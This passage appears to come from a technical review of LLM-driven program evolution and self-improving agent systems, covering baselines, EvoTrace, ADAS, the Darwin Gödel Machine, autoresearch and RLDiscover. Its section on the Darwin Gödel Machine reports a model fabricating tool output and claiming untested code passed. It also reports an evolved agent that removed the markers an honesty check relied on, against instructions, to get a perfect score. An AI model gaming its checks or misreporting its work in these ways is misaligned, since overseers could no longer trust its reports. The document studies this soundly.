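In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested that machinery against two very simple methods. Independent sampling sends the LLM the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling works in generations of 20 programs. From the second generation on, the prompt also includes three programs with their scores, drawn at random from those in the previous generation that ran successfully. It starts afresh after ten generations. Neither method favours high-scoring programs until it picks the best one at the end.

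The team mainly compared against ShinkaEvolve, which has islands, weighted parent selection and a filter against near-copies. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts with very little domain knowledge, and $20 of LLM calls per problem. The tests covered nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, six of which appear here.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
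|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing problem in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
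| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

The AlphaEvolve column is only for reference, because its runs probably had a much larger budget and more domain knowledge. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Independent sampling drew at most 2,000 programs per problem. Choosing the best of 2,000 programs applies about 11 bits of optimization pressure relative to the LLM's unselected output, so on those four problems about 11 bits of selection were enough to match or beat a full evolutionary engine.

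The team ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because testing all three methods cost more than $70 each time, so a small difference on a single problem means little. On the kissing problem, all three methods stayed far below 592, the record before AlphaEvolve. According to Gideoni and colleagues, LLMs tend to write out the vectors directly on this problem and, at least at first, do not extend known constructions.

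The results were much the same in two other fields. On ten programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of hard optimization tasks, each method wrote 50 programs per problem, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, an engine built for such competitions, on six, but independent sampling beat it on only two. Hardly any program ran at the first attempt in these competitions, so the baselines needed an extra step in which the LLM reads error messages and repairs its program.

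A much smaller experiment points the same way. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that had to follow the scientific method on each round, with a hypothesis, a numerical prediction, code, a test and a comparison of the prediction with the result. It wrote a program for finding short recurring patterns in DNA that beat a standard tool across 132 proteins that bind to DNA. In a preplanned ablation, Smith then compared ten versions of the loop with one-shot samples from the same model and prompt. Seven of the ten failed to beat the samples. The full procedure did worse than sampling while using seven to eight times as much text. The best version was a bare loop whose prompt contained only the problem, the interface and the last attempt. This is one researcher's preprint about one task, but the result goes against a system that Smith had built and believed in.

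These results are compatible with the white paper's ablation, since Smith's winning loop and sequential sampling both show the LLM earlier attempts. Sequential sampling did better than independent sampling on four of the nine mathematical problems, worse on two and equally well on three. Some iteration therefore seems to help, but fair comparisons at this scale have not yet shown that more elaborate machinery helps further. Gideoni and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues on formal proofs, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. AlphaEvolve's budgets for the nine problems are unknown, so nobody outside Google can run the same comparison on them.

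### What happens during a run

Final scores do not show how a run reached them, so Pelleriti and colleagues collected complete records of the 121 runs mentioned earlier in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs used OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve with five LLMs, for 100 iterations each. They cover six mathematical problems and ten ALE-Bench contest problems. The dataset contains 10,672 programs with their parents, prompts and scores, so the team could also restart a run from any point and change something.

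Most programs in a run were not ancestors of its best program. Each run had roughly 100 programs, but the best one was a median of six steps from the start on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems.

To find out which edits help, the team had an LLM sort every edit into one or more of nine types. For each type, they computed an odds ratio, which is the odds that an edit of this type raises the score divided by the odds for the other edits. The ratio was 3.58 for edits that add or remove an outside library, 1.61 for edits that make the same computation faster, and 1.55 for edits that replace a core part of the algorithm. For example, if one in ten of the other edits raised the score, a ratio of 3.58 would mean that about 28 in 100 library edits did, and 1.55 would mean that about 15 in 100 core algorithm edits did.

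The most common type of edit was a change to numerical constants, such as a step size. Each such change is less likely to help, but their share of the edits that set a new best score in a run is 1.32 times their share of all edits. The highest ratio, for the library category, is the least certain. It rests on only 104 edits, and when one of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the LLM's labels, the researcher and the LLM failed to agree only on that category.

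To measure how often deleted code returns, the team counted the lines added in each new program that matched a line deleted earlier in its chain of ancestors. The median share of added lines that did so was about 30%, and the typical line came back after five iterations. In one run, the LLM changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old line a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it once more.

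The paper's main text describes these lines as exact copies, but according to its appendix the 30% also includes lines that return with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact copies must be lower. The 30% share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is expected because deleted lines accumulate as a run goes on, but the search still uses part of its budget on code it has already deleted.

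To test whether breakthroughs repeat, the team took 36 moments when a run reached a new best score and sent the LLM the same prompt ten more times for each. The new programs nearly always ran, and almost none was identical to the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's. That is a weak result on problems where even a poor program gets most of the score. For example, 76% of the best sum of radii for 26 circles is about 2.0. The prompt made a decent program likely, but getting the record-setting one was partly luck.

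*What tuning alone recovers.* A program consists of a structure *s* and the constants θ in it. To see how much of a run's gain came from better constants, the team took programs from the middle of a run, froze their structure and tuned the constants. They defined the tuning gap as

Δ(s) = f_evo − max over θ of f(s(θ)),

where f_evo is the best score of the whole evolutionary run. A gap of zero or less means that tuning one unfinished program recovers everything the rest of the run gained.

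An LLM chose up to eight constants to tune in each program and a range for each constant. Bayesian optimization, the method behind Auto-WEKA, then tried 24 settings. This improved 22 of 36 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. The team compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final result of the original run, and 13 matched or beat it. One run on a triangle problem ended with a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886.

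The later part of a program-evolution run on a mathematical problem often uses an LLM for work that tuning, a much older method, can do with much less compute. But the tuned structures in the experiment came from evolution, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning could have replaced the early iterations.

### Public scores and private tests

Each contest problem has a public score, which is available to the search, and a private score from the held-out tests that the contest organizer, AtCoder, used for its final ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored 30 pairs of run and problem on the private tests. In nine of them, the final program had a lower private score than the starting program, even though its public score was higher. The private score rose in about as many pairs and stayed the same in the rest. The changes are in AtCoder's rating points, and a dash means there was no usable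 score.

| Problem | EvoX | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahc015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2,194 |
| ahc024 | 0 | – | +1,606 | −1,610 |
| ahc026 | 0 | 0 | +1,735 | +10 |
| ahc027 | −45 | −489 | −69 | +30 |
| ahc046 | 0 | 0 | −1,995 | 0 |

On ahc024, OpenEvolve found a real improvement, while ShinkaEvolve lost about as much as OpenEvolve gained. On ahc027, three of the four frameworks overfitted, adapting to the public tests at the expense of the private ones. The team concludes that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does. With so few runs behind each entry, the differences between frameworks could easily be luck. As with Auto-WEKA, comparing many candidates on the same few tests is enough to cause overfitting, even without the deliberate-looking exploits that some runs produce.

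Noise in the evaluator has a similar effect. Gideoni and colleagues had several engines design scaffolds, programs that combine several LLM calls to answer one question, for problems from a mathematics competition. The engines scored each scaffold three times on 30 questions. Every winning scaffold lost more than 10% in accuracy on the next year's questions and did worse there than a hand-written rule that asks the LLM the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The winners also scored lower on the original questions when they were scored ten times instead of three, so the engines had partly selected scaffolds that got lucky.

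### How much a better model helps

Georgiev and colleagues compared two LLMs inside AlphaEvolve on the first autocorrelation inequality. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much for input and 30 times as much for output. It gave better suggestions, and the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result. If the calls are equally long, the cheap model still costs roughly a seventh to a fifteenth as much. Running the cheap model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound, at a few dollars in total.

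That calculation covers only the LLM. Each call also produces a program to evaluate, so doubling the number of calls doubles the computing needed for evaluation. This hardly matters when evaluating a program takes seconds, but it does when it takes a hundred hours of computing.

On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Georgiev and colleagues also saw runs with only expensive models do worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. They suggest that a weaker model adds variety because different models produce very different approaches.

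The LLM also affects what kind of edits a run makes. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues measured the share of changed lines that only brought back an old line with new numbers. It was 44% with a Gemini Flash model, 26% with Claude Haiku and 20% with DeepSeek's reasoning model. When the DeepSeek model rewrote whole programs instead of sending edits, its share dropped to 2%, so the edit format mattered more than the model.

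Sander's system set ten circle-packing records while keeping only a single best program, with no population or islands. Each iteration makes one LLM call that asks for a complete replacement, with the last 12 ideas and their results in the prompt. The starting program alone already beat all ten old records, so the new records are weaker evidence for the model's contribution than they first appear.

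The loop raised the starting program's total over 12 targets from 59.39 to 59.98, or about 1%. Most of the gain came in the first five iterations, which cost about $5. The other nine cost nearly $23 and added 0.02. The starting program accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over the old records.

The starting program did so well partly because, like Cognizant's agent, it calculates the best radii exactly for any given centres. Once the centres are fixed, the rules against overlapping and crossing the edge become linear conditions on the radii, which standard software can solve immediately. The search only has to place the centres, so with 26 circles it looks for 52 numbers instead of 78.

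In an earlier version of their study, Gideoni and colleagues applied the same idea by including in the prompt a function that computes the best radii exactly. Independent sampling then found ShinkaEvolve's best packing of 26 circles within 1,000 samples. Without the function, it had stopped at a sum of radii of 2.632. Adding the function, which either the user or the model can supply, helped about as much as the whole evolutionary system.

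### What the user supplies

Users affect a run through the problem they choose, the hints in the prompt and the evaluator. Two external mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its discoveries. Novikov and colleagues report that the two also advised on how to state the problems.

Hints in the prompt can affect the outcome. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes advice to place circles at the corners and edges, make those in the middle larger, and optimize the radii for fixed centres. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known packing in three out of three runs with this prompt and in one out of three with the minimal prompt. With so few runs, the gap could be due to chance. But the same hints made both simple baselines worse, lowering the score from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.63590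 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to prevent the particular mistakes that ShinkaEvolve makes.

AlphaEvolve's poor result on Nikodym sets in two dimensions, described earlier, came from a run without hints, so it doesn't establish the system's limit. The LLM can learn from scores that one set is better than another, but not that mathematicians know a whole family of better sets. A user who knows the literature can tell it that. In their summary of the work on 67 problems, Gideoni and colleagues note that a good formulation, or telling the system about a theorem, can make the difference between an improved bound and a search that gets stuck.

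Of the user's choices, the evaluator has the largest measured effect, and it determines what a candidate can be. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, a candidate is a function that is a weighted sum of standard pieces, and each valid function gives an upper bound on a constant. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all used the first four pieces and reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight pieces and rescaled them to keep the arithmetic stable. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. The better formulation therefore improved the bound by almost 20 times the 0.0002 gained by searching with four pieces.

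The problem statement can also limit the result, whichever search method is used. When the circles in a packing were limited to a radius of 0.1, all three methods ended at the same value, 2.514, well below the usual 2.636.

Finding a good statement of the problem takes work. In the study *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on their own problems for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. A typical user started several short runs on a problem, looked at the results, changed the goal or the score, and only then let a run continue for days. "Intentmaking" is this process of using the system's answers to work out what one wants to ask.

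In one exchange in the study, a mathematician wanted to do a job with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts through a high-dimensional shape) as possible. The score was the number of cuts, so a candidate with six cuts that nearly managed with five scored no better than any other candidate with six. The search found the easy solutions and then wandered. The mathematician proposed partial scores, such as 5.1 for a candidate that almost works with five, but warned that a solution that does 99% of the job may look very different from one that does all of it. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for whatever the cuts missed, so that the search could move around while still preferring complete solutions.

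Users also had to close loopholes that let programs score well without real progress. On the kissing problem, experts found that AlphaEvolve did better with a form of search mode than when they asked for the points directly. The minimal prompts in the $20 runs did not suggest this, which may partly explain why those runs fell so far short of the known record.

The study has no comparison group and its researchers come from Google DeepMind, so it cannot establish how much this refinement raised the score. It does show that experts with an automatic search system still put a great deal of effort into refining the question.

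### What this means for a general engine

Sequential sampling worked on inequalities, programming contests and machine-learning competitions with few changes, largely because it is small and, like the toy engine, contains no knowledge of any of these fields. It fits in one Python file and has three settings of its own. How well it does on a new problem depends mostly on how much the LLM knows about the subject and on whether someone can write a score that rises gradually as solutions get closer to the goal.

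An engine's success in many fields is weak evidence of how well it will do in the next one. If the LLM knows a field poorly, or the only natural score is pass or fail, the engine has little to guide its search. An unchanged engine can also become much more capable when its developers swap in a better LLM or a user rewrites an evaluator.

Part of the user's contribution can also move into a prompt. In the DeepMind study, an LLM assistant drafted the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator for the mathematicians, and its instructions contained what the AlphaEvolve team had learned about framing problems. The search still could not change the evaluator once a run had started. Gideoni and colleagues regard this as the main limit on how open-ended such systems are, because the formulation mattered most in their experiments and the search does not change it.

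## What happens when the loop designs AI systems?

When a search designs AI agents, training scripts or learning algorithms, its score can be as narrow as the share of twenty puzzles solved, but the result may work on many tasks or be used by the search engine in its next run. NAS also searched for AI systems using a narrow score, but the image classifiers it found could not propose new architectures. An LLM that writes code can work on any program built around an LLM, including the one calling it.

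### Searching over agents written as code

In this field, an agent is a program that calls an LLM, usually several times, to plan, use tools and answer. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) named the search for such programs ADAS and divided it into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function, much as researchers divide NAS. Most earlier attempts changed only the wording of an agent's prompts, but the paper's algorithm, Meta Agent Search, can change the whole program. The user supplies a framework of fewer than 100 lines that queries an LLM and formats prompts, and each candidate is one function that takes a task and returns an answer.

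The proposer is an LLM that Hu and colleagues call the meta agent. It reads an archive that starts with hand-designed agents such as chain-of-thought, in which the LLM writes out its reasoning before it answers. The meta agent describes a new idea in words, turns it into code and then reviews the design twice to make sure it is new. The evaluator runs the new agent on validation questions, and if the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to fix it. The archive then stores the agent and its score, good or bad, and the next round begins.

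ARC is a test in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids. On small ARC puzzles, the best agent combined several earlier ones. The third round produced an agent that writes several answers, refines them and merges the best ones. Rounds 5, 11 and 12 added different ways of giving feedback on an answer, and the best agent used all of them.

Hu and colleagues then ran a separate search on each of four benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote the agents, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 powered them.

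| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Search over prompts only | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics in several languages (% correct) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Questions from many subjects (% correct) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (% correct) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The margin of error on the last three rows is about 3 points either way, so the gains on the last two could be noise. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for those questions, which no arrangement of calls to the model can supply. In reading and mathematics, the model mostly had the knowledge it needed, and a better program could catch its mistakes.

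Some of the gains carried over to other tasks. The best agent from the mathematics search scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a different set of mathematics problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. The top three mathematics agents also outscored hand-designed ones on reading comprehension, with 70.4 to 71.9 points. On multi-subject questions they scored between 62.4% and 67.0%, about the same as the hand-designed agents, although the paper claims an advantage in every domain.

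The ARC agents also worked with other models. With Claude Sonnet, the best of them solved 48.3% of the puzzles, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent. But Hu and colleagues picked these agents by their accuracy on the test questions, so the lead they report with GPT-3.5 (13.7% compared with 8.0%) is probably too large.

The meta agent never changes during a search. Hu and colleagues pointed out that it is also an agent, and that the same method could in principle improve it.

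### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took that step by dropping the separate meta agent. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite helps. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each rewrite on a benchmark instead.

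Its candidates are coding agents, each consisting of Python code around an LLM whose weights stay fixed. The first agent has only two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views and overwrites whole files. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chances and existing children lower them, but every agent keeps some chance.
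2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The evaluator tries the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The archive keeps every child that still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The team ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot asks for solutions in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in about two weeks, roughly matching the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced.

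The Polyglot score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain almost a third smaller. The SWE-bench score comes from a subset of at most 200 tasks that were also used to help rank the agents, so it is probably somewhat inflated too.

The winning agents had acquired tools and habits that a human engineer would recognize, such as viewing part of a file, replacing a single piece of text, and making several attempts at a task and having another LLM choose the best. Much of this was useful beyond the original setting. When the team replaced the LLM with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the starting score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot improved the SWE-bench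 score less, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

Two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. In a comparison run without an archive, each new agent replaced the last, and one bad modification made all later modifications harder.

### How the machine gamed a check on its own honesty

The DGM's best-known failure comes from a side experiment. With a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM the objective of fixing this.

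The fabrications had to be detected automatically, so whenever an agent used a tool, its code put special markers into the log. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations and, once it had none, up to 1 more for actually using tools. The final score, at most 2, was the average over three SWE-bench tasks.

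In 150 iterations, the search found one agent that scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Its lineage had improved the logs and then tried methods such as deleting fabricated tool output. Another agent reached the perfect 2.0 after two modifications without solving the problem at all. It had replaced the markers with a different log format, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check had no markers to detect.

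The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents while they modified themselves, and they report that gaming was more frequent without this precaution. Gaming was still possible because the functions relied on markers produced by the agent's own code, which the agent could rewrite. Every agent ran in an isolated environment with time limits and little network access, which protected outside systems but did not prevent gaming. The archive stores each change, so the team could trace the perfect score to a single edit.

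### Editing training code against a short run

A third kind of loop changes the code that trains a model, rather than the agent code that uses a finished one. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which does this for a small language model on a single GPU. An LLM agent may edit anything in the file that contains the model and its training procedure. The file that prepares the data never changes, and a person writes the file that holds the agent's instructions.

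The agent reads the training code, forms a hypothesis, makes an edit and trains the model for five minutes. If the validation loss falls, the edited code becomes the new baseline. Otherwise the agent reverts the edit. The agent keeps only the current best version, not a population.

The published results are Karpathy's own figures, as VentureBeat reported them. One overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, or about 3%. In a two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped. These also worked on larger models. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Before autoresearch, a few changes to the same project between 29 January and 5 February had cut the time by 9%, from 3.04 to 2.76 hours.

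Critics objected that autoresearch was little more than AutoML, as Fortune (2026) reported. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search had been far less powerful. The loop is old, but the proposer is new and can read papers and write code that no one listed in advance. When asked on the forum Hacker News what the agent had done that automatic tuning could not, Karpathy pointed to a second round, which cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours (achierius and karpathy, 2026). The agent had written new architecture code, and some of it helped. But Karpathy had told it before that round to look for ideas in another project that specializes in fast training, so part of the gain came from a hint, as in the circle-packing runs.

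*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* describes a similar loop that improved three training recipes without human help during the search. According to this 2026 paper, the agents combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing as structurally new as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's LLMs.

The measured gains may also overstate the real improvement. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Karpathy's loop and ran it for up to 500 iterations on four tasks: training a small language model, teaching a model to follow instructions, training one on arithmetic problems, and improving a prompt program. By iteration 300, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on separate tests. In the task closest to autoresearch, the loss fell by 0.142 in the loop's own test but only 0.058 on other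 text.

Some of this gap would appear even without overfitting, because the separate tests covered related but different skills. For the arithmetic model, the team compared percentage-point gains on one benchmark with those on others, and a real improvement in arithmetic need not raise a science score by the same amount. The pattern in the edits is harder to explain without overfitting. The agent kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70% as it repeatedly returned to a few that reliably improved the score. When He and colleagues pushed the loop toward neglected kinds of edit and undid changes that a second test did not support, a larger share of the gain carried over to data that no part of the loop had seen.

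### Evolving the learning algorithm itself

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) searches over reinforcement-learning algorithms, the rules that turn an agent's experience into better behaviour. It starts from a working version of a standard algorithm and divides it into five parts, such as the one that processes observations and the one that encourages exploration. An LLM first rewrites one part at a time, then all of them together.

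To choose which part *k* to rewrite next, the search takes the highest value of

r̄ₖ + cₜ · √(ln t / nₖ),

where r̄ₖ is the average relative gain from past rewrites of that part, nₖ is how often the search has tried it, t is the total number of tries and cₜ is a factor that shrinks over time. After ten tries cₜ is about 0.82. A part with four tries and an average gain of 0.20 then has a value of about 0.82, while a part with one try and no gain has about 1.24, so the neglected part comes next.

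Each candidate needs a training run, and results vary widely with the random seed. RLDiscover therefore trains every candidate for 50,000 steps with one seed, the promising ones for 200,000 steps with two, and the last five for a million steps with three. This took about 87 GPU-hours for a batch of 230 candidates. Fully training all of them would have taken an estimated 1,330.

The evolved algorithm beat its starting point on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gains for the three standard algorithms were 40% (SAC), 84% (PPO) and 32% (DQN). However, these runs began with Li and colleagues' own implementations, which were often weak. When they started from strong open-source versions of SAC on nine tasks, all nine still improved, but the median gain was 2.6%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, evolution raised the weak version's score from 5,094 to 9,054, while the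 open-source version scored 11,002 before any search and 11,065 after it.

The largest gains are the least reliable. On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the average score rose from 6.8 to 964.7. The three runs behind that average scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so only one run learned the task.

Li and colleagues also tested whether evolved algorithms transfer to unseen tasks. They took four winners, each from a search on one simulated walking or running task, and tried them on eight other such tasks. Three of the four improved performance on 6 or 7 of the eight tasks. The fourth improved it on only 2 and was worse on average. It changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, which suited its original task, while one of the winners that transferred well scheduled its changes by the fraction of training completed. This is good evidence of transfer within locomotion,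 but the team did not test transfer to robot arms or driving, although they had run searches on both.

Of the 26 winning programs, 24 include some version of the same change, a loss function that limits the effect of large errors. For an error of 10, half the squared error is 50. The Huber loss, a standard alternative from the 1960s, grows only linearly beyond a threshold, and with a threshold of 1 it gives 9.5 for the same error. The idea was presumably common in the training data of the LLM that wrote the programs, so the agreement between searches is weaker evidence than 24 separate discoveries would be.

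### What companies report about their own training

Google used AlphaEvolve to optimize one routine that multiplies large matrices in the training of Gemini, the family of LLMs that AlphaEvolve runs on. These matrices don't fit in a chip's fast memory, so the chip multiplies them in tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tiles, scoring each candidate by its running time on Google's own chips. The rule affects only how the chip divides up the work, so it cannot change the result. In the 2025 white paper, Google reported that the routine became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

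A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so for total training time to fall by 1%, this routine must have taken up about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast version could have saved only that 5%. At 1% each, it would take about 69 savings to halve the training time. One percent of a large training run is still a lot of computing, and Google's engineers had already tuned this routine by hand.

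In their May 2026 summary, Novikov and colleagues give larger figures from customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger sped up the training and use of its models about four times. Inside Google, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. These are all company claims, without a description of the starting point or the tests. They are compatible with the 1% figure for Gemini, since a model that fewer engineers have optimized probably has more room for improvement.

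### When would such gains compound?

A gain compounds if it makes the next gain easier to get, which can happen only if the search process uses what it has produced.

| Loop | Score | Product | Does the product return to the engine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Accuracy on one benchmark | Agent code | No, the meta agent is fixed |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Share of coding tasks solved | Agent code | Yes, but the LLM and the selection of parents are fixed |
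| Autoresearch | Loss after five minutes | Training code | No, a different and much larger model writes the edits |
| RLDiscover | Score on one simulated task | Learning algorithm | No |
| AlphaEvolve on Gemini | Running time of one routine | Rule for choosing tiles | Yes, through cheaper training of its own LLM |

Later systems make more of the engine editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also change how they modify themselves. In the DGM, Zhang and colleagues kept parent selection and archive maintenance fixed to save computation, and they warned that evolving these too could take exponentially more.

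Improvements compound only if a better product, once returned to the engine, is also better at making improvements. The DGM rests on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at editing its own code. In a test of this assumption, the first agent made all the modifications throughout the run. Progress slowed early and the final agents were worse, which supports the assumption. But the first agent could only overwrite whole files, so much of the difference may come from one better editing tool. Such a tool speeds up later work once and need not lead to further improvements. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by a measure of the productivity of an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants). This measure is closer to what matters for compounding than the agent's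 own benchmark score.

The size of successive gains matters as well. If the first round gains *g* and each later round gains *r* times as much as the one before, then for small gains the total over all rounds is roughly

g + g·r + g·r² + … = g / (1 − r), if r is below 1.

If each round's gain is r times the previous one, a first gain of 10% with r = 0.75 leads to a total gain of about 40% over all rounds. The total has no limit if r is 1 or more. Autoresearch's two rounds saved 11% and 8%, a ratio of about 0.76, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and a human gave a new hint between them. RLDiscover's results also point to diminishing returns, since the same search improved a strong algorithm far less than a weak one.

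Little is known about whether the search gets better with practice. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) notes that earlier work on automated AI research mainly measures progress on a single problem, and asks whether an agent's experience on one machine-learning task helps with the next. The DGM transfer tests do not answer this question because they measured how many tasks a finished agent solved on a new benchmark, not how quickly it could improve itself there.

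Finally, the improvement has to affect whatever limits the pace of research. A faster training routine shortens training runs, but not the time people spend choosing problems and writing evaluators. If training takes half of a research cycle and becomes twice as fast, the whole cycle becomes only a third faster. Similarly, each new agent in the DGM's two-week run has to attempt up to 200 coding tasks as a test, and a better agent does not necessarily finish them faster.

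## How does search exploit a flawed evaluator?

A search keeps whatever its evaluator scores highest, including candidates that score high by mistake. Random error alone can cause such mistakes, even with a simple proposer and an evaluator that has no loopholes.

### Selection on noise

Suppose every candidate in a run has a true score of 80 points, and the evaluator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. About two thirds of the measured scores then fall between 79 and 81. The run cannot improve anything because all the candidates are equally good, but it still reports its highest score, which tends to rise with the number of candidates tried.

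| Candidates tried | Optimization pressure (bits) | Winner's expected score | Winner's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 81.5 | 80 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 82.5 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 83.2 | 80 |

Each new candidate is another draw from the same bell curve, and the winner is the luckiest draw. A longer run has more chances of an unusually lucky draw, so its error grows even though the task stays the same. The error keeps growing but more and more slowly, so 10,000 candidates would add only another 0.6 points.

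In a real run the candidates also differ in quality. If their true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the noise has standard deviation τ, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is, in expectation,

σ² / (σ² + τ²).

When σ and τ both equal 1, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 84.6 but has a true score of about 82.3, so half of its lead is real. Late in a run, most candidates descend from the same few programs and resemble one another, so σ may fall to 0.2 while the noise stays the same. The best of 1,000 then scores about 83.3 but has a true score of only 80.1, so nearly all of the apparent progress is luck.

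Noise of this size is common. If a candidate answers 80% of questions correctly in the long run, its score on a random set of 1,600 questions has a standard deviation of 1 point. On 100 questions the standard deviation is 4 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good candidates would score about 92%.

Measuring the winner again removes this kind of error, because the second measurement averages 80. This doesn't work if the evaluator reuses the same questions, since a candidate that happens to suit them will score well every time. Only new questions can show whether a candidate is better in general, as the private tests did for the contest programs in EvoTrace.

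### Four kinds of exploit

A program that scores well by luck doesn't pass that advantage on to its children, whose scores fall back to the average. The evaluator's other flaws are more dangerous because code that exploits them keeps working when a later program copies it.

| What the exploit touches | What goes wrong | Does the high score repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | Random error favours one candidate | No |
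| A gap in the proxy | The evaluator correctly measures something other than the objective | Yes |
| The evaluator's code | The evaluator fails to compute what its author intended | Yes, until someone fixes the code |
| Systems outside the test | The candidate uses or changes something that its designers did not count as part of the test | Only while that system is within reach |

The Darwin Gödel Machine removed its log markers, so the checking functions could no longer compute what they were meant to. This case therefore belongs in the third row.

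### Gaps in the proxy

For decades, researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures had shared stories of search exploiting flawed evaluators, mostly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts, some involving bugs that nobody had noticed. These anecdotes cannot show how often exploits occur, because people tell the memorable ones, but they do show that even a simple search can find an exploit.

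In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. He wanted creatures that could travel, and he scored them on speed. Evolution produced tall, rigid towers that gained a lot of speed by falling over. Anyone watching the simulation could see the problem, and the remedy was to let each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed.

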